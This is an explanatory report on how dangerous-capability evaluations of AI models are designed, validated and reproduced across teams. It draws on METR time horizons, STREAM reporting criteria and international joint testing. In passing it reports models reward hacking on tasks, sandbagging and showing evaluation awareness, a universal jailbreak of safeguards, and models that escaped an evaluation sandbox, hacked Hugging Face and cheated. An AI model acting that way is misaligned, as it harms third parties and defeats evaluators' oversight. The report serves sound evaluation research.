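# Validity of dangerous-capability evaluations across teams, operators and deployments

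## What these evaluations measure, and who runs them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can perform tasks that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers use the results, along with other evidence, to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards to put around it. Specialists usually design these tests in a controlled setting. Other teams then run them, some with less training, and often on a system with different tools or settings from the one the designers used. The same test can therefore produce different results when different teams run it, and it takes care to work out which differences matter.

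### One evaluation, from threat to verdict

Before testing a model's hacking ability, evaluators have to settle who might do what with it. A skill, however impressive, is dangerous only when it weakens an existing barrier between a particular actor and a particular harm, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. For example, a criminal group might have money and computers but nobody skilled enough to carry an intrusion from the first foothold through to control of a company's network. The evaluators would then want to know whether the model could supply the missing skill.

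Evaluators need an environment for the model to act in, here a cyber range, which is a practice network of machines with planted weaknesses. A language model on its own only produces text, so they also need a harness, the software that gives the model its prompts and tools, keeps a memory of what it has done and lets it retry after a failure. They set a budget, often in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A scorer then marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The scorer can be a simple script that checks whether the model retrieved a secret file from the last machine. The model version, settings, harness, tools, budget and safeguards make up the configuration, and the score applies to the whole configuration.

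These choices can change the score substantially. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, which keeps the relevant context as a session grows long. OpenAI also cites a cyber-range study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget.

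In the last step, the developer compares the evidence with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which its own policy or a regulator requires stronger safeguards. This usually takes judgment. If the model takes over the range in 5% of attempts, at $50 an attempt, and the attempts are independent, the criminal group should expect to pay 50/0.05 = $1,000 per success, which it could easily afford. The developer has to weigh that low cost against the fact that a practice range without defenders is an easier target than a guarded network. If it concludes that the model is over the threshold, one response is to make the system decline certain tasks for the general public, as KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains.

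### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when someone repeats it and changes only things that should not matter. Validity is the degree to which the evidence supports the claim people draw from the result. A test can be reliable without being valid. Suppose the builders of the cyber range left a file of solutions on one of the machines, and the model finds it and scores 100% on every run. The test is reliable, but the score measures the ability to find a file, so it is not evidence that the model can break into networks.

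Evaluators call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score by exploiting the task or the scorer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given level of reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. According to OpenAI, METR's first-pass results for GPT-5.4 implied a horizon of roughly 13 hours, but human reviewers found that some of the successes were reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours without them. A second run with the uncorrected scoring might well have produced an estimate near 13 hours again.

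In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS, the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the evaluation. Any score they earned that way would not show how well they could do the intended tasks, though the break-in was itself strong evidence of hacking ability.

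Reliability still matters because it limits what a single result can support. If a score varies between 20% and 80% from run to run for no known reason, one run is poor evidence for almost any claim about the model.

### Same team, other team, other setting

Repeatability means that the same team gets the same result when it runs the test again with the same setup. Results rarely match exactly, because language models normally generate text partly at random, and one early mistake can make a long intrusion fail. A team that has run its test only once does not know how much its results vary.

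A result is reproducible if another team gets the same result on the same system. This can depend on anything the first team did but did not write down. The second team may install the range slightly differently, or count an attempt as a success when the first team excluded it as reward hacking. If the first team cannot repeat its own result, a disagreement with the second team is hard to interpret.

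Transportability is whether a conclusion holds in another setting, and perfect agreement between laboratories does not guarantee it. CSIS gives an example from biology. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A separate trial with 153 participants in a wet laboratory found that AI had no significant effect on whether they completed a multistage procedure. The two results are compatible. The laboratory trial does not establish that AI had no effect, and it used models from mid-2025. Still, the result on written protocols was not enough evidence to infer that people would succeed in the laboratory.

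Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of humans losing control of AI, said in a KPBS article that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that there are more sources of variance each time the scope widens, from a model to a system to several interacting agents.

### Three kinds of claim

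The validity of a test depends on the claim it is meant to support, so we need to know what that claim is. OpenAI distinguishes three such claims in its playbook, and leaves open how outside teams should test what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do.

A claim of capability under strong elicitation concerns the best credible performance a system can give. Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to draw out that performance. They should use the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use, and report why their setup is a fair substitute for such a user's. If performance is still improving at the largest budget available to them, the score is a lower bound on the system's capability.

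A claim about safeguard performance concerns the protections around a model, and testing it requires the kinds of attack an adversary would use. When AISI's experts attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards, they found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that drew out forbidden cyber content across the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that kept the pattern in place from turn to turn. A test that used only plain requests would have missed the jailbreak, and could have supported only a narrower claim about resistance to simple prompting.

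When evaluators compare systems, testing them under the same conditions matters more than getting the best performance from each. They therefore fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either a shared harness or a small set of harnesses chosen in advance. METR's time-horizon work follows this pattern. When METR enlarged its task suite and switched software frameworks, it reported the changes and re-evaluated models under the new setup so that a gap between two models would not merely reflect the switch.

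The same score can support one of these claims but not another. Suppose a model with its safeguards switched on is given 100 hacking tasks. It solves 30, fails at 30 and refuses 40. A second model, under the same conditions, solves 45. Allowing for chance, this shows that the second configuration completed more of these tasks. It doesn't show that the second model is more capable, because the first might have solved anywhere from none to all of the tasks it refused. Its score without refusals could therefore be anywhere between 30 and 70, a range that includes 45. The 40 refusals don't show that the safeguards are robust, since nobody tried to get round them. But if the safeguards should have stopped the 30 tasks the first model solved, the result does show that they let some harmful work through.

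OpenAI has an interest in these matters because it is one of the developers under evaluation and asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline of its models through Codex, its own product. The distinction between the claims does not depend on that request, and readers can apply it to OpenAI's results as easily as to anyone else's.

### Measurement error and real difference

When two teams report different scores, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may have tested different things. Some notation helps. Let T(c) be the success rate that configuration c would show over unlimited, faultless runs of the test. A team's reported score is then

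Y = T(c) + e

where e is measurement error: chance variation, plus anything the team got wrong in running or scoring the test. If teams A and B both test c, the true rate cancels and their scores differ by e_A − e_B. They ought to agree closely, and a large gap means that something went wrong. If A tests c₁ and B tests c₂, the gap is

Y_A − Y_B = [T(c₁) − T(c₂)] + [e_A − e_B]

and the two scores alone do not reveal how much of it belongs to each bracket. For that, at least one team has to run the other's configuration. Statisticians have measures of agreement for the purpose, but the measures are of little use if nobody recorded the configurations.

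In the AISI study, a team with 10 million tokens and a team with 100 million could have reported very different scores without either making an error, because their configurations differed. Two teams' scores can also match and both be wrong if the teams use the same faulty scorer. This is one reason validating a test includes checking the tasks and the scorer themselves.

What counts as error depends on the claim a score is used to support. Suppose a harness without compaction lowers GPT-5.5's score. The lower score may be accurate for that configuration, but it is too low as a measure of what GPT-5.5 can do at its best. OpenAI calls this kind of avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure. Two teams can therefore agree on every number and still disagree about whether the test worked, because they are using it to support different claims.

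### Who runs the tests

Much of the testing still happens inside the companies that build the models, Kumari reported in late 2026 in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Government institutes such as AISI also test models. Independent evaluators include METR, SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception and strategic underperformance. More recently, contractors have started doing this work too. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will evaluate models and test safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

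The outside teams often work in a hurry. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release, but that it received only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Independence is another difficulty. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses, and METR has disclosed that free use of companies' products gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. KPBS reports all of this, along with an estimate that the field has only a few dozen organisations.

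That number is likely to grow. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic committed in September to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The pledge is voluntary and nonbinding, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*, and includes the use of independent external audits.

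Anthropic has so far done more to carry this out. In October it began giving METR employee-like access, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff have company hardware and office space, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risks. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, has less access and needs approval to publish.

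OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes researchers who consider the arrangement much narrower than Altman's promise. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff not on an approved list. OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The subject of the work matters more for this report, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes it as alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Transluce, for instance, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). More teams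 are therefore entering the laboratories, but this first phase will do little to show whether two teams get the same result from the same dangerous-capability test.

In AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and practitioners called on each company to embed several evaluation organisations and to let them share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's staff.

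New laws will also bring in auditors. Illinois Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to *United States*, Tam's survey of the new American rules. *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) describes these as audits of developers' safety practices. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its procedures without rerunning any capability tests. California's new laws will require anyone who conducts a covered AI audit there to register with the state from 2029, but they do not require developers to obtain an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. In Congress, bills from both parties would require independent audits and evaluations before deployment, but none had become law as of late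 November 2026.

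## How a test is validated under controlled conditions

The designers of a dangerous-capability test need evidence that it works when they run it themselves before another team can rerun it or an auditor can rely on it. They gather this evidence in steps, starting with a description of the threat and ending with a close reading of what the model did. The early steps matter most, because even perfect scoring doesn't help if the task has little to do with the threat.

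### From a threat to a task

The designers begin with a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm, how they would do it and which skill they lack. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, gives an invented example. A small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 wants to make a dangerous pathogen, and specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier. The designers would therefore test whether the AI model gives expert advice on technique in a form that novices can follow.

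A threat model fails if it leaves out a way of causing the harm, and later checks on the test won't reveal the gap. Threat models are also hard for outsiders to review. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* points out that detailed ones often draw on highly sensitive information about particular actors.

Nobody can safely test whether a model would help someone start an epidemic, so designers choose a proxy, a safer task that stands in for the dangerous one. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to define the capability they want to measure, state what the test leaves out and explain why the tasks suit the purpose. That reasoning is the first evidence for the proxy, but better evidence comes from comparing its results with those of more realistic studies, such as trials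 in which people attempt a harmless version of the task with and without the model. Convenience often leads designers to choose a poor proxy, and NAAIMES warns that once they decide to score automatically, they tend to favor whatever a machine can easily mark.

### When failure on a proxy is reassuring

Developers often infer from a low score on a proxy task that a model lacks the dangerous capability. According to *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), this inference is valid only if any model that can do the dangerous task can also do the proxy task. The reverse need not hold, because a model that passes the proxy task but cannot do the dangerous one produces a false alarm rather than a missed danger.

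The argument holds for a cyber range that copies a company's network exactly, leaving out only its defenders. Any attack on the machines that would succeed against the defended network would also succeed against the copy. So a model that cannot take over the copy cannot take over the real machines with the same tools and budget.

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) gives a biological example where the argument fails. The Forum, an industry body, describes the ideas needed for a novel biological threat as an agreed bottleneck, a barrier that experts think stands between an actor and the harm. Evaluators might therefore test whether a model can come up with such ideas. But a group that has settled on a known agent doesn't need new ideas, and a model that is poor at inventing threats could still help it with problems in the laboratory. The Forum adds that an attacker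 could combine two models, one good at ideas and the other at carrying them out, even when each fails the test on its own. In cybersecurity, UK AISI similarly found that performance varied greatly across domains, so a low score in one was not enough to judge how much help a model might give in another.

Strict necessity is rare, so it helps to see how the argument weakens as exceptions appear. Suppose evaluators put the chance that a model can do the dangerous task at 30% before the test, and that 60% of incapable models would fail the proxy. If only 5% of capable models would fail it, a failure brings the chance down to

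(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.70) ≈ 3%.

If 40% of capable models would fail the proxy because there is another route to the harm, the same result lowers the chance only to 22%.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify a proxy when the concern is misuse by people, provided the evaluators understand the routes to harm as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify one for AI systems acting on their own, which might cause harm by routes no human would take. They conclude that regulators should require developers to list and justify such assumptions, and should halt development where the justification is inadequate. This rule is drastic, because they say many of the assumptions can't currently be justified. One can reject the rule and still accept the reasoning behind it. They still want evaluations to continue, because a test can reveal danger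 even when it can't establish safety.

### Checking the task and the scorer

Specialists next review the questions and the marking scheme. In STREAM's model example, two people with doctorates in microbiology write the scheme, two others check it independently, and the team drops five questions on which they disagree. The review leaves a record of what the experts disputed and why. It can fail if all the reviewers overlook the same problem. Dropping every disputed question also risks removing some of the hardest practical knowledge from the test, because experts disagree about it.

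The designers then need to show that the task can be solved, most simply by having a person complete it in the same environment with the files and tools the model will have. Otherwise, a model might score zero only because a file is missing. A single human success still leaves some doubt, because the person may have needed more steps than the model is allowed, and the scorer may reject other solutions that are equally correct.

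A human baseline records how well, or how fast, a defined group of people does the task. UK AISI has to decide how expert the participants should be, how long they get, whether they can use the internet and whether they have a reason to try hard. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, show how much a baseline can add. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemical and biological scores only with those of other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the other three. The comparison is flawed on one test, about troubleshooting virology experiments, because the experts answered a harder version of the questions than Gemini did.

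With a baseline, evaluators can decide before a run what a score would mean. In another of STREAM's invented examples, the evaluators register in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence against expert-level laboratory troubleshooting, because picking an answer from a list is easier than giving good advice in a real laboratory. A higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill. This is the proxy argument, with an easier version of the task as the proxy. UK AISI drafts the whole report, except for the results, before it gets access to the model.

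The team checks the scorer by giving it answers whose correct marks they already know, including right answers in an unexpected form. If the scorer is a judge model (a language model that marks another model's output), they also compare its marks with those of human experts on a representative sample. In STREAM's example, three experts re-mark 192 of 1,920 answers, and the rank correlation with the judge is about 0.8, which means the judge and the experts put the answers in a similar order. The correlation would be the same if the judge gave every answer ten points too many, so a team whose model is near a threshold should also report the average difference in marks.

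### Elicitation and the five hazards

Elicitation begins once the evaluators trust the task and the scorer. They change the prompts, tools and budget until more effort brings little improvement, and record every setting they try. They should tune the setup on one group of tasks and report the score on another, because a setup can work better on the tasks used to tune it than on others. NAAIMES calls mixing the two groups one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests setting aside two to five tasks for exploration, then using 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the reported score. This split can make the reported score imprecise. A suite of 100 tasks would leave at most 30 for the final run, giving a margin of error of about 18 points either way if the success rate is near 50%. NAAIMES notes that a large suite needs a smaller share for tuning.

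Performance may level off only because the evaluators have run out of ideas. Users often find better prompts and tools in the months after a release, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a safety margin or giving the result an expiry date.

OpenAI's playbook names five hazards that can distort the score that comes out of all this.

| Hazard | What happens | Effect on the score | One way to look for it |
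|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The model gets credit by exploiting the task or scorer | Too high | Read the successful runs |
| Refusals | The model declines work it could do | Too low | Count refusals and retest a version with fewer restrictions |
| Contamination | The model met the tasks or answers in training, or finds them during the test | Too high | See whether it can reproduce details of a task before solving it |
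| Broken tasks | Missing files, wrong answer keys or unstated requirements make success unfairly hard or impossible | Usually too low | Have a person solve the task |
| Sandbagging | The model deliberately underperforms | Too low | Test it where a high score would have consequences it might want to avoid |

The direction of the error matters because evaluators draw different conclusions from high and low scores. Refusals, most broken tasks and sandbagging can make a dangerous model look safe. Reward hacking and contamination are more likely to cause a false alarm, although a broken task can also cause one if its designers leave the answer in a hidden file. The errors can also cancel. Suppose a model fails ten broken tasks that it could otherwise have done, and passes ten others only by cheating. Its total score is correct by luck, and will change as soon as another team repairs one of the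 faults.

Sandbagging is the hardest of the five to rule out. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might stop its release or lead developers to remove a capability. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on both versions of one question set and 99.6% on another task. These scores are evidence that it did not sandbag in this test, but Apollo also found signs in about half the runs that the model suspected it was being evaluated.

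Evaluators find many of these problems by reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did. METR runs each task six times and flags suspicious runs by hand, by keyword search and with language models. Several people then check the flagged runs. This review cut GPT-5.4's estimated horizon by more than half. It fails when the flagging misses a clever shortcut, so NAAIMES recommends checking automated scanners against human labels. The transcripts may also come from a compressed or misconfigured version of the model, which a hosting company can serve without the evaluators noticing. To catch this, NAAIMES suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores.

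### METR's time horizons as a worked case

METR's time-horizon suite shows how these steps work in practice, and why human baselines are so difficult to get. METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). To find a model's horizon, METR runs the model on tasks of many lengths and fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

where t is the human time for a task, and a and b are numbers fitted to the model's results. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the curve crosses one half, which is e^(a/b).

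A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours, or that it has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

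METR gets the human times by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person finishes in four hours and another in nine, the task counts as √(4 × 9) = 6 hours. Where it has no reliable times, METR uses experts' estimates or the time someone needed while testing the task for faults.

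Those estimates matter most at the top of the scale. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Only 5 of the 31 had measured human times, down from 6 in the smaller suite. The extra tasks narrowed the range of uncertainty METR reported for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, and the upper end fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR calculates the range by resampling tasks and runs, which treats the human times as exact.

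Errors in the human times could make a horizon too long or too short. METR thinks its times are probably too long compared with those of professionals who already know the project. But it also leaves out failed attempts. In the example above, a third person who gave up after 20 hours would not change the six-hour figure, even though the attempt suggests that the task takes longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. Uncertainty in individual human times widened the ranges by only 14%, but a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. The rate at which horizons double barely changed. ErnestScribbler is a pseudonymous forum author who used AI to write nearly all the code, so the exact figures need checking. The pattern is plausible,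 though, because averaging over many tasks tends to reduce random errors but not an error that all the tasks share.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 systems on the 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model's horizon can therefore increase from 3 minutes to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

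A short time horizon on METR's tasks is fairly reassuring if the threat requires long software work. The tasks are tidier than real projects, and models do worse as tasks get messier, so a model that fails the tidy version is unlikely to manage the real one. A short horizon is much weaker evidence about threats that depend on biology or persuasion. A long horizon doesn't show that a model can cause harm, because a model that succeeds at tidy tasks may still fail at messier ones.

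By May 2026 METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with this suite. A further METR update in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks allow the test to measure longer horizons, but they make measured baselines even harder to obtain, because each attempt at a month-long task costs a month of an expert's pay and some of the experts will fail.

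### Faults in existing task sets

METR's January revision also gives an idea of how many faults remain in a task set after careful people have built and used it. METR removed 15 of the 170 original tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, together about a third of the suite. The usual reasons were confusing instructions, tasks that were easy to reward-hack and errors in the scoring. With the new and repaired tasks, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6. METR attributes such changes mainly to the tasks and to chance. (In March it also corrected a mistake in the curve fitting, so the January figures are no longer current.)

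These are mostly software tasks, and the share of faulty ones may be quite different in tests of biological or chemical capability. McCaslin and colleagues cite work by Justen in which scores on several biology benchmarks levelled off well below 100%, which suggests that some of the answer keys there are also wrong. One of these benchmarks was the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which developers use in judging whether a model is safe. Evaluators who don't know about such errors could mistake a limit of the test for a limit of the model's ability.

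### The record another team needs

Another team can examine these checks only if the first team wrote them down. STREAM lists 28 reporting criteria, which cover the threat and what a score would show about it, the questions and marking, the model version and elicitation, the results with their uncertainty, the human baseline, and the conclusions the developer drew. Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a standard for full credit. For example, a report that uses a judge model must at least say whether anyone compared it with human markers, and full credit usually requires a measure of how well they agreed.

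Under one of STREAM's criteria, developers should report when they depart from the test designer's recommended method, and a case in Reed and colleagues' study shows why. For its report on o3, OpenAI used a version of SecureBio's virology test with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models with its recommended version, which requires finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Scores on the easier version had probably reached their ceiling, which hid the improvement.

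Reed and two colleagues, who had all helped to write the STREAM reporting standard, applied it to three reports from spring 2025, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report. No report met the other seven. None included an example question, a full description of its elicitation or a concrete account of what evidence would show its conclusion to be wrong. The reports came out before STREAM did, so these gaps are not evidence that developers ignored it, but they do show that even comparatively detailed reports left out information an outside team would need.

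STREAM is a standard for reporting, so following it doesn't make a test valid. A developer could satisfy every criterion while describing a badly designed test. A complete STREAM report also isn't enough to repeat a test. A team also needs the records NAAIMES recommends keeping: the exact code and prompts, all the settings, the company that hosted the model, and full logs of both the model and the judge.

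Some of this material is dangerous to publish, because a biological test may contain details of a pathogen or of a difficult step in making a weapon. Publishing the questions would also contaminate the test for future models. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers redact such details, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. The drawback is that readers then have to trust the institute, but developers can limit what they withhold. The number of questions and runs, the model version, the human baseline and the agreement between markers would rarely help anyone build a weapon. The main hazards are the questions, the answers and any working method for defeating safeguards. A team that wants to rerun the test will still need controlled access to these. The institute's statement is stronger evidence if it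 has rerun part of the test than if it has only read the material.

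## What happens when different teams run the same test

Government AI institutes have been running the same tests since 2024 through a network now called NAAIMES. It was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (UK AISI, 2026). The network published three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. Its members mainly wanted to improve their methods, but the exercises are also partly replication experiments, because several teams ran the same benchmarks on the same models and then tried to explain why their results differed.

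### A pilot with school mathematics

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore AI safety institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on two public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions the passage doesn't answer, to check whether the model makes up an answer. Neither tests a dangerous capability, and the institutes acknowledged that both were probably too easy to separate strong models, but they accepted this because they wanted to study the process of joint testing. The scores below come from Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

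| Institute | GSM8K accuracy (%) | SQuAD 2.0 F1 score (%) | Prompt used for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, then 96.2 after debugging | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

All three teams gave the model the same GSM8K questions, showed it eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The US and Singapore teams also used the same eight examples, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the US score. The teams shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they allowed the model different numbers of tokens for its reasoning. After the teams corrected for these differences,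 Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

Details like these can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong. If a model ends with "she has $18.00 left" and the program accepts only "18", the model gets no credit. If the token limit cuts the model off just before its answer, the program finds no answer or marks a number from the model's working instead.

Singapore's first result, 89.9%, is a believable score for a strong model, so on its own it would have given readers little reason to doubt it. The fault came to light because two other teams had run the test. Even afterwards, the UK and US results differed by 1.6 points. If the margins in the table are standard errors, the standard error of that gap is √(0.6² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.8 points, about half the gap itself. This calculation assumes the two teams drew separate samples of questions. If they used the same questions, luck in the choice of questions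 largely cancels out, and the gap is a stronger sign that something in the setups still differed. The teams could check by comparing their marks question by question.

### When a gap is an error

The gap on SQuAD 2.0 was larger, at 9.4 points between the US and the UK, but none of the teams had necessarily made a mistake. They had deliberately written different prompts to see how much the prompts would matter. In the earlier notation, most of the GSM8K gap was measurement error, e_A − e_B, while the SQuAD gap was mainly a difference between configurations, T(c₁) − T(c₂).

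The way SQuAD marks answers makes it easy to see why a prompt could have this effect. The F1 score combines precision P, the share of the words in the model's answer that belong to the correct answer, with recall R, the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the key has "Isaac Newton", a model that answers "Newton" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so it scores about 0.67. A ten-word sentence containing the full name has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.2, so it scores about 0.33. An instruction to answer in as few words as possible could therefore raise a model's score without improving its comprehension of the passage.

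The Singapore and UK prompts, as described, differed only in their four examples, so the examples are a likely cause of the 4.2-point gap between their scores. The US prompt differed from the UK prompt in its reasoning and instructions, and the US team also spent extra time optimizing it. Nobody can tell from these scores how much each change contributed.

A parser that marks correct answers wrong is an error whatever the test is meant to measure, but whether a token limit is an error depends on the test's purpose. UK AISI's cyber-range study varied the token limit deliberately. In the pilot, the limit counted as an error because the teams meant to run the same test and weren't trying to measure how well the model does arithmetic when cut off. If Singapore had set out to measure performance under a tight limit, a lower score could have been a valid result.

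Whether the lower SQuAD scores are a problem also depends on the claim. If a team wants to know the best the model can do, 73.3% is too low, since the US team got 82.7% from the same model. If a team wants to compare two models, it could reasonably use the simpler prompt for both. Singapore AISI describes two remedies the institutes discussed. Teams can register their methods before the test to prevent accidental differences, and they can report the spread of scores across several prompting strategies to make deliberate differences informative.

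The size of these gaps is a poor guide to the gaps in tests of dangerous capabilities, which use different tasks and scorers. Many hacking tests require the model to submit an exact string, so the scorer has fewer ways to misread its answer, but the practice machines the model attacks can go wrong in many more ways.

### Three institutes on a hacking test

The network's second exercise covered how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third included hacking. The network published its results in July 2025, and Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, give the full account. (Another strand, led by Singapore, tested fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, and found that judge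 models often disagreed with human markers.)

UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models, which the report calls Model E and Model F, on two sets of capture-the-flag tasks. In these tasks, the model has to get past some form of protection to find a hidden string. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks, and InterCode has 79 easier ones. The teams agreed on a baseline with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and tools for running Python and Bash. For Cybench, they used shared code written by the US institute, CAISI.

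The institutes ran this baseline to make sure that their setups were consistent. Each then changed different settings, and other institutes helped to analyse the results. This divided the work sensibly but makes the exercise a weak test of reproducibility. Seah and colleagues don't state each institute's baseline scores, so readers can't tell how closely the three teams agreed. We would know much more if every institute had published its baseline scores or repeated one of the others' variations.

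The exercise does help show which settings a second team has to copy. The choice of benchmark made the biggest difference by far. In one set of baseline runs, Model E solved about 68% of InterCode tasks and 11% of Cybench tasks, and Model F solved about 57% and 8%. Among the settings, only temperature had a clear effect in the main statistical analysis, and only for one model. The confidence intervals were wide, so smaller effects could have gone unnoticed.

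Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and the published accounts disagree about which model was sensitive to it. UK AISI's blog post, *International joint testing exercise*, names Model F. The full report names Model E in its results chapters but Model F in its list of key findings, in almost the same words as the blog post. The results chapters are more credible because they contain the analyses. The statistical model showed a significant decline for Model E and none for Model F, and Model E's average InterCode score fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. Most likely, someone swapped the labels while writing the summary, which would lead a team relying on it to tune the wrong model.

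Higher temperatures did less harm to Model F than to Model E. This may be because the institutes ran Model F with two further settings that stop a model from choosing very unlikely words, and ran Model E with neither. Two teams can therefore both report "temperature 0.7" and still have different setups.

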